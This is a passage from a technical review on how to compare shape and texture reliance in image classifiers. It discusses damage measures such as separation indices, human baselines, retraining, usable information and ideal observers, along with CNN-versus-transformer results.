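Meaningless categories would therefore reach a $J$ of about 1.8. On 800 new pictures, the same directions would give a $J$ of only about $(16-1)/(800-16) = 0.02$, which is the separation expected by chance between random groups.

Suppressed pictures fall between these two cases. A very mild operator leaves each picture's features almost where they were, so the accidental separation remains. A strong operator can move the features so far that the pictures behave like fresh ones. With meaningless labels, $J$ would then drop from 1.8 to 0.02 and the SDI would be 0.99, even though there was no category information to destroy. The SDI may therefore partly measure how far an operator moves a picture's features.

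How much this matters depends on the $J$ of the clean pictures with their true labels, which Jiang and colleagues do not report in their main text. The accidental part would be minor if that $J$ were 20, but more than half if it were 3.

The effect on the comparison of shape and texture is untested, but it could favour texture. Distortion moves detail that blur only weakens, so distortion might destroy the accidental separation faster and receive an SDI that overstates the real damage. At equal SDI, blur would then have destroyed more category information, which alone could make CNNs do worse under blur. The pilot figures suggest that the representative distortion had a higher SDI than the representative blur. This is consistent with that explanation, but also with the distortion really being more harmful.

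Three tests could help show whether the SDI measures category damage. Researchers could fit the space to one set of photographs and calculate $J$ on another, since ImageNet has far more than 50 pictures of each everyday category. They could also shuffle the labels of the 800 photographs and repeat the procedure. If the SDI of these meaningless categories rose with the strength of blur and distortion much as the real SDI does, the index would mostly be measuring movement in the feature space. Finally, they could calculate the SDI for the five-pixel translation that Jiang and colleagues used against the low-level scores, which should be close to 0 if the index is a good measure of category damage.

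Keeping fewer principal components would also help. With 50 components, random labels would produce a $J$ of only about 0.07, but the discarded components may contain real information about the categories.

LDA also uses only weighted sums of the features, a limitation that held-out pictures would not fix. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can hold a lot of information in a form that such a linear predictor can't use. With the fixed features, LDA might therefore rate a stretched cat as badly damaged even though a CNN or a person would still recognize it easily.

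### Human viewers

People are an attractive reference observer because the categories are human ones. If people can still name the object in an altered picture, the picture still contains enough information to identify it. Burgert and colleagues' human results allow a rough version of this measure.

People retained 96.5% of their accuracy after the three-by-three shuffle, which disrupts global shape, and 97.9% after the bilateral filter. Judged by human accuracy, the two operators do almost the same damage, and the filter does slightly less. But 11 of the 12 networks, all except EfficientNet, lost more accuracy under the filter than under the shuffle. Most of the differences are small. The four transformers differ by only 1 or 2 percentage points, but the difference is about 10 points for ConvMixer, a CNN that works on image patches, and 8 for the ResNet-50 with modern training.

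This comparison favours texture over global shape, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues. It can't be extended to local shape, because the six-by-six shuffle reduced human accuracy to 76.3% and no texture condition reduced it nearly as much. One crude correction is to divide each network's retained accuracy by the human figure for the same condition, so that a score of 1 means the network kept as much of its accuracy as people did.

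| Network | Global shape | Local shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| EfficientNet | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| DeiT | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

After the correction, local shape is still the lowest score for all eight CNNs in the study. For the standard ResNet-50 it is less than half the texture score, so Burgert and colleagues' main result isn't just due to the shuffled pictures being harder for people. For the transformers DeiT, CLIP and Swin, the correction makes texture the lowest score, though by very little.

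The results also depend on the scoring rule. When a network's highest-ranked category counted as its answer, without the 0.5 threshold, the standard ResNet-50's corrected scores were 0.47 for local shape and 0.86 for texture, while ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.98 for both. Local shape therefore scores clearly lower than texture in the older ResNet-50, but not in every modern CNN.

Dividing a network's score by the human score assumes that the human score is the share of pictures that are still recognizable, and that networks can't recognize the rest. A correction for each picture would be better, but the human data are too sparse. With 20 participants and five versions of every photograph, only four people saw each version. Burgert and colleagues estimate the consistency of human answers across individual pictures at 0.542, compared with 0.646 for networks.

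A more serious problem is that people's accuracy was close to perfect. Somebody who can recognize a cat by its face, fur, outline or posture can lose two of these cues and still give the right answer. Two operators that barely reduce people's accuracy could therefore destroy quite different amounts of information, so the similar scores of 96.5% and 97.9% are weak evidence of equal damage.

Researchers could avoid this ceiling by strengthening each operator until people got about three quarters of the pictures right, then testing the networks at those settings. The six-by-six shuffle is already close to that level. The texture filter would have to be much stronger, but Burgert and colleagues' measurements suggest that heavy smoothing also damages edges. Showing people the pictures for less time, or giving both people and networks smaller pictures, would bring people's accuracy below the ceiling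 without a stronger filter.

People also prefer some cues to others, and they showed a strong shape bias in Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict experiment. If people largely ignore texture, smoothing it away will lower their accuracy only a little, even if texture identifies the category well, so human accuracy would underestimate the damage done by the texture filter. Calibrating by human performance is therefore a good way to test whether a network depends on texture more than people do, but a poorer way to test whether two operators destroyed equal amounts of information.

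### Retrained classifiers

A network may fail on an altered picture simply because its training images included nothing like it. Blur, tile seams and stretched contours are rare in ordinary training photographs. Accuracy can therefore fall even if the picture still contains plenty of category information and the network doesn't depend much on the suppressed feature. Neither the SDI nor human accuracy shows how much of the drop in a network's accuracy comes from this unfamiliarity.

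Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed the problem with a procedure called remove and retrain. They wanted to evaluate methods that rank the pixels of a picture by their importance to a network's answer. A common test was to delete the pixels that a method ranked highest and see how much worse the network did. Hooker and colleagues added a training step:

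1. Train a network on the original pictures and use the method under evaluation to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures. Hooker and colleagues did this five times for each condition.
4. Measure the new networks' accuracy on the altered test pictures.

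Because the new network is trained on altered pictures, its remaining loss of accuracy should mainly reflect missing information. Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining by deleting 90% of the pixels at random. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while new networks trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%.

Writing $A_{\text{re}}$ for the accuracy of the retrained network, the total drop has two parts:

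$$A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{sup}} = (A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{re}}) + (A_{\text{re}} - A_{\text{sup}})$$

In this experiment, retraining recovered 63.0 of the 76.2 percentage points lost. The remaining 13.2 points are an estimate of the damage to category information. About 83% of the drop was therefore not due to lost information, at least for a retrained ResNet-50.

To apply the procedure to shape and texture, researchers would train one set of classifiers on blurred pictures and another on distorted pictures. They could then look for settings at which the retrained classifiers lose equal accuracy, and compare the original network's losses at those settings. This would match blurring and distortion by damage, but the original network's losses would still include the effect of unfamiliar pictures. The accuracy that retraining recovers reflects both unfamiliarity and reliance on the suppressed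 feature, because training on blurred pictures can help a network that depends on texture as well as one confused by blur.

Geirhos and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on images in the style of paintings. A network trained on ordinary photographs had the correct category among its top five guesses for only 16.4% of these images. The same architecture reached 79.0% after training on them, compared with 92.9% when trained and tested on ordinary photographs. Most of the initial failure was therefore not due to missing category information. These figures don't show whether the first network failed because it needed the original textures or because the painted textures interfered with recognition.

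Geirhos and colleagues also trained BagNets, which are restricted to small windows of the picture. The table gives top-five accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of picture.

| Network | Ordinary pictures | Painted pictures | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 85% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 86.4% | 48.9% | 57% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | 80.3% | 29.3% | 36% |
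| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 70.0% | 10.0% | 14% |

The painted pictures are the same in every row, but the estimated damage ranges from mild to almost total. A network that can relate distant parts of the picture still recovers most of the category information, while a network restricted to nine-pixel windows recovers very little. Damage measured by retraining depends on what the retrained network can learn, so it is not a neutral measure.

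### What retraining hides

A retrained network also differs from the one under test, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. It may learn to use features that the original never used. *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (2020) shuffled the positions of features in the late layers of VGG-16 during training. The network reached 73.51% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.96% without shuffling. VGG-16 can evidently learn to do without spatial information in its late layers, but this doesn't show that an ordinarily trained VGG-16 ignores it.

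Hooker and colleagues' artificial data show the same difference. Each example consisted of 16 numbers, all containing noise from a shared source, and only four carried information about the label. When the researchers deleted the 12 uninformative numbers first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until the researchers began deleting the informative numbers. They took this as evidence that tests without retraining are misleading.

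The equations behind the data suggest that the original model did depend on the 12 deleted numbers, even though they contain no information about the label. Because the noise is shared, a model can use those 12 to estimate it and subtract it from the other four. A retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using only the remaining four. Retraining therefore correctly shows that the deleted numbers were unnecessary, but it hides the original model's use of them, which makes it better suited to measuring damage than reliance.

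Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that information left in the pictures can raise a retrained network's accuracy even when the deleted pixels were the ones the original network used. Part of this problem arises only when the procedure deletes different pixels from each picture. For example, stripes might be the strongest evidence for "zebra" and weaker evidence for "tiger". If the procedure deletes the stripes from the zebras but leaves them on the tigers, stripes become a perfect sign of a tiger. A blur applied equally to all pictures does not create this kind of clue, but a retrained network can still switch to a redundant feature that the original ignored.

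As a compromise, Cai and colleagues freeze the original network and retrain only its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into category scores. In one version, they also keep the highest-ranked pixels and delete the rest. With a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the training passes, this version was about 100 times faster than full retraining.

For shape and texture, freezing the network and training a new last layer would be a good way to study unfamiliarity. If the new layer restored most of a ResNet-50's accuracy on blurred pictures, the earlier layers must still be extracting useful category information from them. But this would be a poor way to match operators, because the estimate of damage would depend on the same features whose reliance on shape or texture is being tested. The SDI's fixed features were meant to avoid this circularity.

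There are less demanding controls for unfamiliarity. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) scrambled the positions of features inside CNNs, either across the whole picture or only among neighbours. Accuracy fell much less when the scrambling was local. The paper concludes that the larger loss came from destroying the arrangement rather than from side effects of scrambling. This is useful evidence, but local scrambling moves features a shorter distance, so its side effects may also be weaker.

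Another solution is to replace the deleted information with ordinary values. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) did this with artificial sequences of measurements. They knew the distribution that generated the data, so they could draw replacement values from it and keep the altered sequences similar to the network's training data. Nobody knows this distribution for photographs. A generative model could supply plausible replacements, but Cai and colleagues warn that this gives researchers less control over what they change.

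### Usable information

In classical information theory, the mutual information between a picture and its category measures how much an observer with unlimited ability could learn about the category from the picture. This makes it a poor measure of the damage done by many image operators. If a program shuffled the tiles of every picture in the same way, an unlimited observer could put them back, so the mutual information would be unchanged even though an ordinary classifier might no longer recognize the category.

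Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited observer with a chosen family of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$. The family might contain all linear classifiers or all the functions that a particular neural network can learn. Each predictor $f$ takes a picture $X$ and assigns a probability to every category. The remaining uncertainty about the true category $Y$ is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can achieve:

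$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct category, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures. The penalty is 0 when the predictor is certain of the right answer and grows as the probability falls. The usable information is the uncertainty without the picture minus the uncertainty with it:

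$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

With 16 equally common categories, the uncertainty without the picture is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. The table shows the case where the best predictor gives the correct category the same probability on every picture.

| Pictures | Probability of correct category | Remaining uncertainty | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
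| Clean | 1/2 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Blurred | 1/4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Distorted | 1/4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Uniform grey | 1/16 | 4 bits | 0 bits |

Blur and distortion each remove one of the three usable bits, so comparing them at these settings would match the damage for this family of predictors. Processing the picture can also increase usable information, but it can't increase mutual information. For example, putting shuffled tiles back in order gives no new information to an observer with unlimited computing power, but it may help a CNN a great deal.

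The SDI is closely related to a special case of usable information. Xu and colleagues show that usable information is proportional to $R^2$, the explained share of variation also used in the overfitting calculation, when the predictors are linear and the error follows a particular model. The SDI keeps its directions fixed after suppression, while usable information allows the best predictor to change. The SDI also differs from the usual estimate of usable information, which tests the predictor on held-out data.

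In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) used the measure in what amounts to a suppression experiment on text. The task was to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each version of the text, they trained the language model BERT and measured the usable information in new examples. Shuffling the words reduced it by only 5% to 8%, depending on the correct answer, while removing the first sentence reduced it by about half. Shuffling and deletion have no shared scale of strength, but their effects can be compared in bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest doing the same with image filters.

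Their results also show why new examples are necessary. BERT and three other language models began to overfit as training continued. By the tenth pass through the data, their estimated usable information on test examples was at its lowest, although their accuracy had declined only slightly. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error, which is tighter for simpler model families and larger samples. But a very simple family may miss real relations between pictures and categories.

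Usable information can also reduce the ceiling problem. If a classifier's probability for the correct category falls from 0.99 to 0.60 on every picture, its accuracy stays at 100%, but the usable information falls by about 0.7 bits. Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, report a similar case in which neural networks classified brain scans as containing zero, one or two artificial spots. Between two stages of one network's training, accuracy rose only from 0.96 to 0.97, while usable information rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

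However, they describe calculating usable information on the training scans and accuracy on separate test scans. Some of the extra improvement could therefore be overfitting, which also affects the SDI.

Lu, Sengupta and colleagues compared degraded brain scans with versions that a neural network had restored. In one setting, small observer networks detected a spot better in the restored scans, while larger ones did better with the degraded scans. The restoration had apparently made some information easier to use but destroyed other information that only the larger networks could use. The effects of blur and distortion could also depend on the observer, so settings that do equal damage for one observer may do unequal damage for another.

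The most convincing matched comparison would therefore use several retrained observers, including a CNN and a transformer but not the network under test, and measure usable information on held-out photographs. Full retraining at every combination of blur and distortion settings would take a lot of compute, but a few strengths of each operator might be enough. If settings with equal SDI also left equal usable information for these observers, the measure of damage would be unlikely to explain Jiang and colleagues' texture result. If the more damaging operator varied by observer, researchers would have to report which observer they used to match the operators, and the ranking of shape and texture might change with that choice.

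## Whether reliance should be judged against how informative a cue is

Even with a perfect measure of damage, researchers would have to decide whether to match operators by damage. That decision depends on what they mean by reliance, which has two meanings in this debate.

*Total reliance* is how much worse recognition would be without a cue. Removing a cue that carries more information about the category should harm recognition more, because a good classifier makes more use of such a cue. Adjusting two operators until they do equal damage removes this difference, which is part of what the experiment was supposed to measure.

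*Excess reliance* is a network's dependence on a cue beyond what the available information explains. If more pictures can be identified by shape than by texture, any good classifier will lose more accuracy when shape is removed, so the larger loss is not evidence of a bias. To measure excess reliance, researchers have to match how much category information each suppression removes or correct for the difference.

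### A hundred images

Suppose 60 of 100 images are identifiable only by shape, 20 only by texture and 20 by either. A network that uses all the information recognizes all 100. It fails on 60 without shape and on 20 without texture. Now suppose a milder operator destroys the shape cue in only a third of the shape-only images. The network then fails on 20 images, the same number as when texture is completely removed.

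Both results are correct, and they measure different things. The network's total reliance on shape is three times that on texture, but it has no excess reliance on either, because it fails only on images that no classifier could still identify.

Complete removal takes the same share of each cue because it removes all of both. Removing half of each would give losses of 30 and 10, so the ratio would stay the same. The milder operator instead equalizes total damage, measured here as the number of images that become unidentifiable. To do that, it has to leave two thirds of the shape-only images identifiable while removing texture from every image.

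For this network, the equal-shares method ranks shape first and the equal-total-damage method gives a tie. The two methods can also produce opposite rankings, as with a second network that uses texture perfectly but misses a quarter of the shape cues, spread evenly over the images. Before any suppression, this network correctly classifies 45 of the shape-only images and all 40 of the others.

| | Network that uses everything | Network that misses a quarter of the shape cues |
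|---|---|---|
| Recognized at first | 100 | 85 |
| Lost when all shape goes | 60 | 45 |
| Lost when all texture goes | 20 | 25 |
| Lost when a third of the shape-only images lose their shape | 20 | 15 |

With equal shares, the second network loses 45 images when shape is removed and 25 when texture is removed, so it relies more on shape. With equal total damage, it loses 15 and 25, so it relies more on texture. Both differences from the first network arise because the second uses shape poorly. When texture is removed, it loses five more images because it can't recognize their shape. When a third of the shape-only images lose their shape, it loses five fewer because it never recognized those five.

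Burgert and colleagues could therefore be right that a CNN relies more on shape, even if Jiang and colleagues are also right that the same CNN relies more on texture. The example shows only that this is possible, because nobody has counted how many ImageNet photographs can be identified by each cue.

### The meanings behind the measurements

Burgert and colleagues measure something close to total reliance, and they attribute differences between datasets to the information in the images. Networks trained on satellite images lost a good deal of accuracy when texture was weakened. The researchers link this to categories such as fields and residential areas, which have texture-like patterns. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, except on a set of chest scans that was already grayscale. These findings about total reliance are reasonable, but they don't show that the satellite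 networks use texture more than they should.

Jiang and colleagues' objection still matters for total reliance, because Burgert and colleagues did not remove equal shares of shape and texture. But the remedy would be to remove equal shares, or to remove each cue completely, rather than to equalize total damage.

Jiang and colleagues define reliance in a way that sounds like total reliance, but their matched comparison is better suited to excess reliance. If texture carries little category information, even a blur that removes all of it will reach only a modest SDI. The comparison would then be between the complete loss of texture and a mild distortion of shape, and would not test how the network performs when most of the shape is gone.

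Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, put the idea of excess reliance into a formula. They generated artificial data with two features. The "core" feature predicted the label more reliably, while the "shortcut" feature was easier for a network to extract. Their reliance score is positive when a classifier's answers follow the shortcut feature more closely and negative when they follow the core feature more closely. The network's bias is its score minus that of the best possible classifier:

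$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

If the best classifier scored −0.4 and a network scored 0.1, the bias would be 0.5. The subtraction is necessary because the best classifier may use the shortcut feature too.

Linear networks showed little bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced one, and deeper networks were more biased. In an image version, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square. A ResNet-18 relied on the larger object's colour even when the smaller object's colour was a better guide to the class. The researchers could calculate the optimal score because they had generated the data themselves, giving each class a normal distribution with the same spread. LDA is the best possible classifier for such data. The SDI also uses LDA, but LDA is not guaranteed to be optimal for photographs.

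### Ideal observers and efficiency

Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999), in *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers*, illustrate this problem with two sets of faces, both filtered so that only fine detail remains. If people can identify the faces in the first set but not the second, they may be using the detail in the second set badly, or the filter may have made all the faces in that set look alike. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

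The standard solution is to compare people with an ideal observer, which uses the stimulus as well as possible. As Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, explain, it requires three things:

- a generative model, which gives the probability of each state of the world and of each image that the state could produce
- a task, with a cost for every kind of error
- a rule that chooses the answer with the lowest expected cost

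When all errors are equally bad, the rule is to pick the most probable answer. The modern version of the idea comes from work on signal detection in the 1950s, and in the late 1970s Horace Barlow extended it to tasks such as judging the symmetry of patterns.

Comparing error rates directly is often impractical, because people may be close to chance on a task where the ideal observer makes only a few mistakes. Researchers therefore add visual noise and measure how strong the image must be for each observer to reach the same accuracy:

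$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{E_{\text{ideal}}}{E_{\text{human}}}$$

$E$ is the energy of the image at that point, which is proportional to the square of its contrast. If a person needs ten times as much energy as the ideal observer, the efficiency is 10%. Each condition has its own benchmark, so researchers don't have to find a blur and a distortion that do equal damage. A low efficiency means the person used the remaining information badly, however much remained.

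Parish and Sperling (1991), in *Object Spatial Frequencies, Retinal Spatial Frequencies, Noise*, found that raw performance and efficiency can give opposite rankings. They filtered the 26 capital letters into bands from coarse to fine and added noise filtered in the same way. People tolerated the most noise in the finest band, but that band also contained the most information, and their efficiency there was only about 10%. They made the best use of the available information in a much coarser band, with about 1.5 cycles of light and dark over the height of a letter, where efficiency peaked at 42%. The experiment presented each band alone rather than removing it, so it doesn't measure total reliance, but it shows the same need to separate how much information a cue contains from how well people use it.

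Braje, Tjan and Legge (1995), in *Human Efficiency for Recognizing and Detecting Low-pass Filtered Objects*, applied the method to blur. Earlier work had put human efficiency at recognizing simple solid objects at only 2.7% to 7.8%, possibly because people ignore fine detail. If so, blurring the pictures should hurt the ideal observer's performance but not people's, and efficiency should rise. Efficiency did not improve, so Braje and colleagues rejected that explanation, though the only participants were two of the researchers. The same logic would apply to a CNN. If the network ignored texture, blurring the texture away should raise its efficiency.

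The method has also changed the interpretation of older results. Geisler traced visual information from the stimulus through the first stages of the eye and argued that differences in the stimuli and in the eye's optics may explain many effects that researchers had attributed to neural mechanisms.

### Why photographs are difficult

An ideal observer for photographs would need the probability of every possible picture of a cat, a car or a bottle. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, note that realistic models of this kind are only now becoming practical for object recognition. Researchers have therefore built most ideal observers for simple artificial images.

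Even for letters, Parish and Sperling could not calculate the ideal observer's performance exactly, because their stimuli were both filtered and rounded to 256 brightness levels at each of 8,100 pixels. They estimated it from two substitute observers. One received extra information about each stimulus and did slightly better than the ideal, while the other estimated that information crudely and did slightly worse. The signal-to-noise ratios that the two observers needed differed by a factor of about two. Efficiency depends on the square of that ratio, so the true efficiencies could be roughly half or twice the estimates. The gap between 42% and 10% is about as wide as this uncertainty at its worst, so the ranking of the bands is probably right.

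Clear photographs are a problem because, as Braje and colleagues point out, the comparison is usually meaningful only if something keeps the ideal observer below 100% correct. Without noise, even Parish and Sperling's weaker substitute identified every letter in the coarsest band, where people were at chance. An ideal observer might also recognize every blurred or shuffled photograph, and then neither operator would count as damaging. Usable information avoids this by limiting the observer's abilities. Adding noise would also work, but the relative damage done by blur and distortion could then depend on the kind of noise.

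Researchers have built ideal observers for natural images when the task is narrow. *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance* describes one that judges how fast an image is moving, and reports that human performance paralleled the ideal. Speed is a single quantity that an experimenter can set exactly, but nobody can list every way a cat might look.

Yuille and Kersten suggest using deep networks trained on large datasets as approximate ideal observers. In a suppression experiment, these would be much like the retrained classifiers discussed earlier. They are only approximate because a better network may always be found, and people still outperform them on many tasks. On those tasks, a person's efficiency would exceed 100%, which is impossible with a true ideal observer. If a network seems to rely too much on texture when measured against such a benchmark,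 the reason could also be that the benchmark uses shape poorly.

### Redundant cues

If either cue alone were enough to identify each of the 100 images, a network that used both would have no total reliance on either, even though it would fail on every image if both were removed.

Removing both cues shows that the network needs at least one of them, but not how to divide the credit. One option is the Shapley value from game theory, which here averages the number of images the network loses when a cue is removed first and when it is removed last. In the original example, the network that uses everything loses 60 images if shape is removed first and 80 if texture is already gone, an average of 70. For texture, the losses are 20 and 40, an average of 30. The averages add up to 100 because the method splits the credit for the 20 redundant images equally.

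Excess reliance on a cue is easier to detect when cues are fully redundant, as in Kayyam's gratings and dots, because any drop in performance after removing one cue must come from the network or from artefacts of the operator.

Redundancy also complicates the question of how informative a cue is, because a cue can be informative alone but add nothing to another. The artificial data of Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues provide an example. The best classifier gives the shortcut feature a weight proportional to

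$$\mu_s - \sigma\mu_c$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$ measure how strongly the shortcut and core features indicate the label, and $\sigma$ is the correlation between the features within each class. In their main experiments, the core feature alone predicted the label 90% of the time, which corresponds to $\mu_c = 1.28$, and the correlation was 0.6. The weight is therefore zero when $\mu_s = 0.6 \times 1.28 = 0.77$. A shortcut feature of that strength is right 78% of the time on its own, but it is only a noisy copy of the core feature. A network that relied on it at all would have excess reliance, although anyone who tested the feature alone would find it quite informative.

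A redundant cue can still be useful when images are poor. Braje and colleagues note that coarse and fine detail often carry the same information, but using both improves the chance of detecting that information if the noise in each is independent. A network might lose almost nothing when texture is removed from a clear photograph, but much more when it is removed from a dark or grainy one. The high-confidence photographs in both suppression studies probably contain more redundant cues than ordinary ones, so the studies may underestimate how much networks rely on each cue in everyday use.

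## Which other interpretability findings depend on comparable damage

The dispute over shape and texture concerns two operators applied to the same network. Researchers also apply one operator to several datasets or several networks, and some remove parts of the network instead of parts of the picture. Only some of these comparisons depend on comparable damage.

| What differs | Example | Is comparable damage necessary? | What else could explain unequal drops |
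|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Blur and distortion on one ResNet-50 | Yes | Seams and other side effects |
| The dataset | One texture filter on everyday photographs and satellite images | Yes | Different accuracy on the originals, number and balance of categories |
| The network | One blur on a CNN and a ViT | No, because both classify the same altered pictures | Training on similar alterations, different accuracy on the originals |

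In the first two rows, damage is comparable if it removes the same share of each cue when measuring total reliance, or the same amount of category information when measuring excess reliance.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of five medical and five satellite image collections. The medical collections cover tissue slides, blood cells, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. They trained every network from random weights and varied the training images only by cropping and mirroring. They then compared how suppression affected performance on these collections and on everyday photographs, using the rescaled measure that sets chance performance to 0.

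Shuffling harmed the medical and satellite networks less than it harmed networks for everyday photographs. Grayscale conversion greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections. The texture filter substantially reduced accuracy on all five satellite collections, and removing colour also reduced it.

The colour result for medical images is convincing evidence of total reliance, because grayscale conversion removes all the hue from every colour collection. But it is weak evidence of excess reliance. Laboratories stain tissue and blood cells to give different structures different colours, so hue probably identifies the category more often in these images than in photographs of cats and cars. Any good classifier would then lose more accuracy on the medical images when hue is removed.

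The texture result for satellite images is less secure, because the filter removes only part of the texture and the share it removes may vary between image collections. Burgert and colleagues checked their operators on ImageNet photographs, in which one object often fills much of the picture. There, a filter with a 12-pixel window smooths a cat's fur. In an aerial picture, a whole car may be only a dozen pixels long, so the same filter could blur away the cars in a car park. The resulting drop in performance would count as reliance on texture, even though the network had lost small shapes.

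Scale also affects how much information shuffling destroys. A tile size that cuts a cat's face in half may fit several complete houses in a satellite picture, and a shuffled picture of farmland still looks like farmland. The satellite networks' tolerance of shuffling may therefore show only that shuffling destroyed little category information. Retraining a ResNet-50 on each collection's altered pictures would help to show how much was left. This would take fairly little compute, because all of these collections are far smaller than ImageNet.

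The rescaled measure can also mislead when some categories are much more common than others. The ResNet-50 classified 79% of the skin lesions correctly, but its accuracy averaged over the seven categories was only 54%. About two thirds of the pictures in that collection show ordinary moles. A network that had lost all information and always answered "mole" would therefore be right about 67% of the time, whereas the formula puts chance at one in seven:

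$$\frac{0.67 - 0.14}{0.79 - 0.14} \approx 0.8$$

The network would seem to have kept four fifths of its ability. Averaging accuracy over the seven categories avoids this mistake, because a network that always answers "mole" then scores one in seven.

### CNNs and vision transformers

Jiang and colleagues tested five transformers on the same altered pictures as their five CNNs. The table gives the percentage of accuracy retained at the pilot study's settings.

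| Network | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 79.5 | 84.2 | 96.9 |
| BEiTv2 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 98.8 |
| DeiT3 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 99.1 |
| ViT, trained on ImageNet | 73.1 | 78.4 | 90.3 |
| ViT, CLIP | 85.2 | 85.9 | 95.1 |
| Mean of the transformers | 83.6 | 84.2 | 96.0 |
| Mean of the CNNs | 68.3 | 72.3 | 91.5 |

On average, the transformers retained 15 percentage points more than the CNNs under blur, 12 more under distortion and 5 more in grayscale. Both groups saw identical pictures, so unequal damage can't explain these gaps. The groups separate completely under distortion, where the weakest transformer retained 78.4% and the best CNN 74.5%. They overlap under blur, because EfficientNet did slightly better than the ViT trained on ImageNet.

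Jiang and colleagues also compared the groups at many strengths of each operator. Under blur, the transformers led over most of the range, and their lead grew as the SDI rose. Under distortion, the two groups were similar at a low SDI, but the CNNs declined faster at a high one. The possible flaws in the SDI hardly matter here, because plotting the results against the width of the blur instead would change the shape of the curves but not the gap between the groups at any setting.

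However, the networks also differ in training, so the gap doesn't show that the transformer design makes a network more robust. The published recipe for DeiT3 alters every training picture with grayscale conversion, Gaussian blur or solarization (inverting bright pixels). DeiT3 has the highest scores in the table for blur and grayscale, but not for distortion, which its training didn't include. Leaving DeiT3 out lowers the transformers' mean under blur to 81.1%, still 13 points above the CNNs' mean. CLIP may also have trained on many blurry or grey pictures.

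Training alone can produce gaps of this size, as Burgert and colleagues found with two ResNet-50s. To isolate the effect of design, researchers would have to train CNNs and transformers on the same pictures, with the same alterations, for the same length of time.

Accuracy on the original pictures also matters, because retained accuracy is a ratio. In the same experiment, EfficientNet retained 0.892 of its accuracy under the texture filter, and the standard ResNet-50 retained 0.795. But EfficientNet started from 85.6% and the ResNet-50 from 95.4%, so both classified about 76% of the filtered pictures correctly. EfficientNet looks more robust mainly because its accuracy on the original pictures was lower. Reporting accuracy on the original and filtered pictures along with the ratio would make such cases easy to spot.

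### A test with brain responses

Jiang and colleagues then asked whether the difference between CNNs and transformers extends beyond classification. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains high-resolution brain scans of eight people who viewed thousands of photographs. The test had three steps:

1. Feed clean training photographs to a network and fit a linear model that predicts each person's response at each point on the visual cortex from the network's features.
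2. Keep this model fixed and use it to make predictions from new photographs, and from blurred and distorted versions of them.
3. Compare both sets of predictions with the person's measured responses to the original photographs.

The score at each point is the share of the explainable variation in the response that the model predicts:

$$E = \frac{\max(0,\, r)^2}{N}, \qquad \Delta E = E_{\text{clean}} - E_{\text{sup}}$$

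Here $r$ is the correlation between predicted and measured responses across the test photographs. The noise ceiling $N$ is the share of the variation that a perfect model could predict, given that a person's responses to the same picture vary. The effect of suppression is the drop $\Delta E$.

Jiang and colleagues averaged the scores over the eight people and then over the five networks in each group. Scores dropped less for the transformers than for the CNNs under both blur and distortion. As with classification, this comparison doesn't need matched damage. Comparing blur with distortion would, because the test used only the two unmatched settings from the pilot study.

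A different form of the baseline problem affects $\Delta E$, because it is an absolute drop. Suppose one network's score falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and another's from 0.30 to 0.22. The second drop is smaller (0.08 against 0.10), but the second network has lost 27% of its score and the first only 20%. The share of the score retained would be easier to compare with the classification results.

The people in the scanner never saw the altered pictures, so the test measures how well a network's features for a blurred photograph predict the brain's response to the sharp one. A network scores well if blur hardly changes its features, even though blur may well change the response in a human brain. The transformers' advantage is evidence that their features are stable, but not that they process blurred pictures as people do. Testing that would require scanning people while they look at blurred and distorted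 photographs.

### Ablations inside a network

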